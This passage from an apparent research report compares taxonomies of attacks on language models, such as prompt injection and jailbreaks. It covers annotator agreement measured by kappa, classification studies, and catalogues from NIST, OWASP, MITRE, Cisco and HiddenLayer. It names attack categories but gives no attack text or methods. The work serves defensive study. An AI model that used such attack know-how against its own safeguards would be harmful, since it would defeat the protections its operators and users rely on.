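*P*ₒ is the share of cases on which the two people agree. *P*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each person uses each label.

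In an invented example, two analysts label 100 attacks as injections or jailbreaks. Each calls 60 of them injections and 40 jailbreaks. They both choose "injection" for 45 attacks and both choose "jailbreak" for 25, so they agree on 70 per cent. By chance, both would choose "injection" 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent of the time and "jailbreak" 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent of the time, which makes 52 per cent. Kappa is therefore

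*κ* = (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.18 / 0.48 = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these analysts achieved only three eighths of the possible improvement over chance. If all the categories were merged into one, they would agree on all 100 attacks, but this would be no improvement over chance, because chance agreement would also be 100 per cent. Kappa would then be undefined, since the formula would give zero divided by zero.

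A related measure, Fleiss' kappa, works for larger groups of annotators. *JailMeter* (2026) reports 0.86 for three people who annotated 100 items in a dataset for evaluating jailbreaks. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) reports only 0.053 for six language models that sorted prompts by type of cyberattack. The models agreed much more on narrow categories such as keylogging and password cracking (at least 0.60 each) than on "malware" (0.37). Narrow categories can therefore be easier to apply than broad ones if they describe something concrete.

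Iyer and colleagues come closest to testing a taxonomy that includes both jailbreaks and injections. Their main scheme is a grid of four targets and six techniques, which gives 24 cells. Two people who classified the same 115 attacks chose the same cell 86.1 per cent of the time, and kappa for the narrowest categories was 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6 later reclassified 200 attacks that another model had sorted. It chose the same target for 94.5 per cent of them but the same cell for only 80.5 per cent. The attacker's target may be easier to recognise than the technique, though some of the difference is due to there being only four targets to choose from.

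Damianakis and Psounis compared a model's labels for 300 attacks with labels the first author had assigned without seeing the model's answers. The scores were 0.97 for the six classes and 0.92 for techniques, where 1 is a perfect match. A model can therefore reproduce the judgement of someone who designed the taxonomy, but two outsiders might agree less often. The scores also don't correct for chance, and 99 per cent of the attacks in the main collection belong to the same class, usually along with other classes.

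None of these studies measures how often people agree on whether an attack is an injection or a jailbreak, and neither Cisco's announcement nor HiddenLayer's posts give agreement figures for their attack categories. A good test would have security staff label the same attacks using Cisco's old categories, its new ones, and a scheme with separate fields, then choose a control for each attack. A scheme would fail if staff agreed on the labels but chose the wrong controls.

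### Who maintains the schemes and who uses them

The official catalogues are the strongest candidates for a shared vocabulary, because NIST wrote its terms for other standards to use and OWASP maps its list to other frameworks. MLCommons, an industry consortium, also published a scheme in 2026. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the scheme divides single-message jailbreaks by how they manipulate the model and doesn't cover agents.

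Cisco and HiddenLayer each maintain a taxonomy, and the documented users are mainly the companies themselves. Cisco bases its filters' labels on its taxonomy, and HiddenLayer's testers use theirs to plan attacks and report results. HiddenLayer also takes proposals for new entries from outsiders, who should explain what is new about an entry and how it differs from existing ones.

These taxonomies are less well connected to the official catalogues. Parker and colleagues suggest placing HiddenLayer's techniques beneath the prompt injection entries of OWASP and MITRE, but this is HiddenLayer's own suggestion. In its 2025 report, Cisco planned a catalogue of controls for each technique and proposed adding its categories to STIX, a standard format for exchanging information about threats. That could let two companies' security software share reports of prompt attacks automatically, provided each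 company knew which version of the categories the other was using.

Other companies continue to publish taxonomies. Sophos' *A double-edged bleeding edge* presents one that covers both attacks that use AI and attacks against it. People who propose a new scheme tend to justify it by pointing to gaps in older ones, not always accurately. Cisco's 2025 report states that MITRE's catalogue prescribes no controls, but the catalogue's entry for indirect prompt injection lists mitigations. Parker and colleagues acknowledged that they were adding to the existing schemes, joking that theirs was "yet another standard".

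Another taxonomy adds to the confusion if it gives familiar attacks new numbers that readers have to translate. But many existing schemes describe different aspects of an attack. Damianakis and Psounis found 1,488 categories in the 44 schemes they compared, and 709 of them described something other than how the attacker constructs the text, such as its delivery or goal. One record can include such categories as separate fields.

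A company can record attacks consistently before the industry agrees on one vocabulary. It can log each attack's source, boundary, technique and effect, then convert the record to a particular catalogue's number when a customer or auditor asks for it. It should keep the original record and note which version of the catalogue the number comes from.
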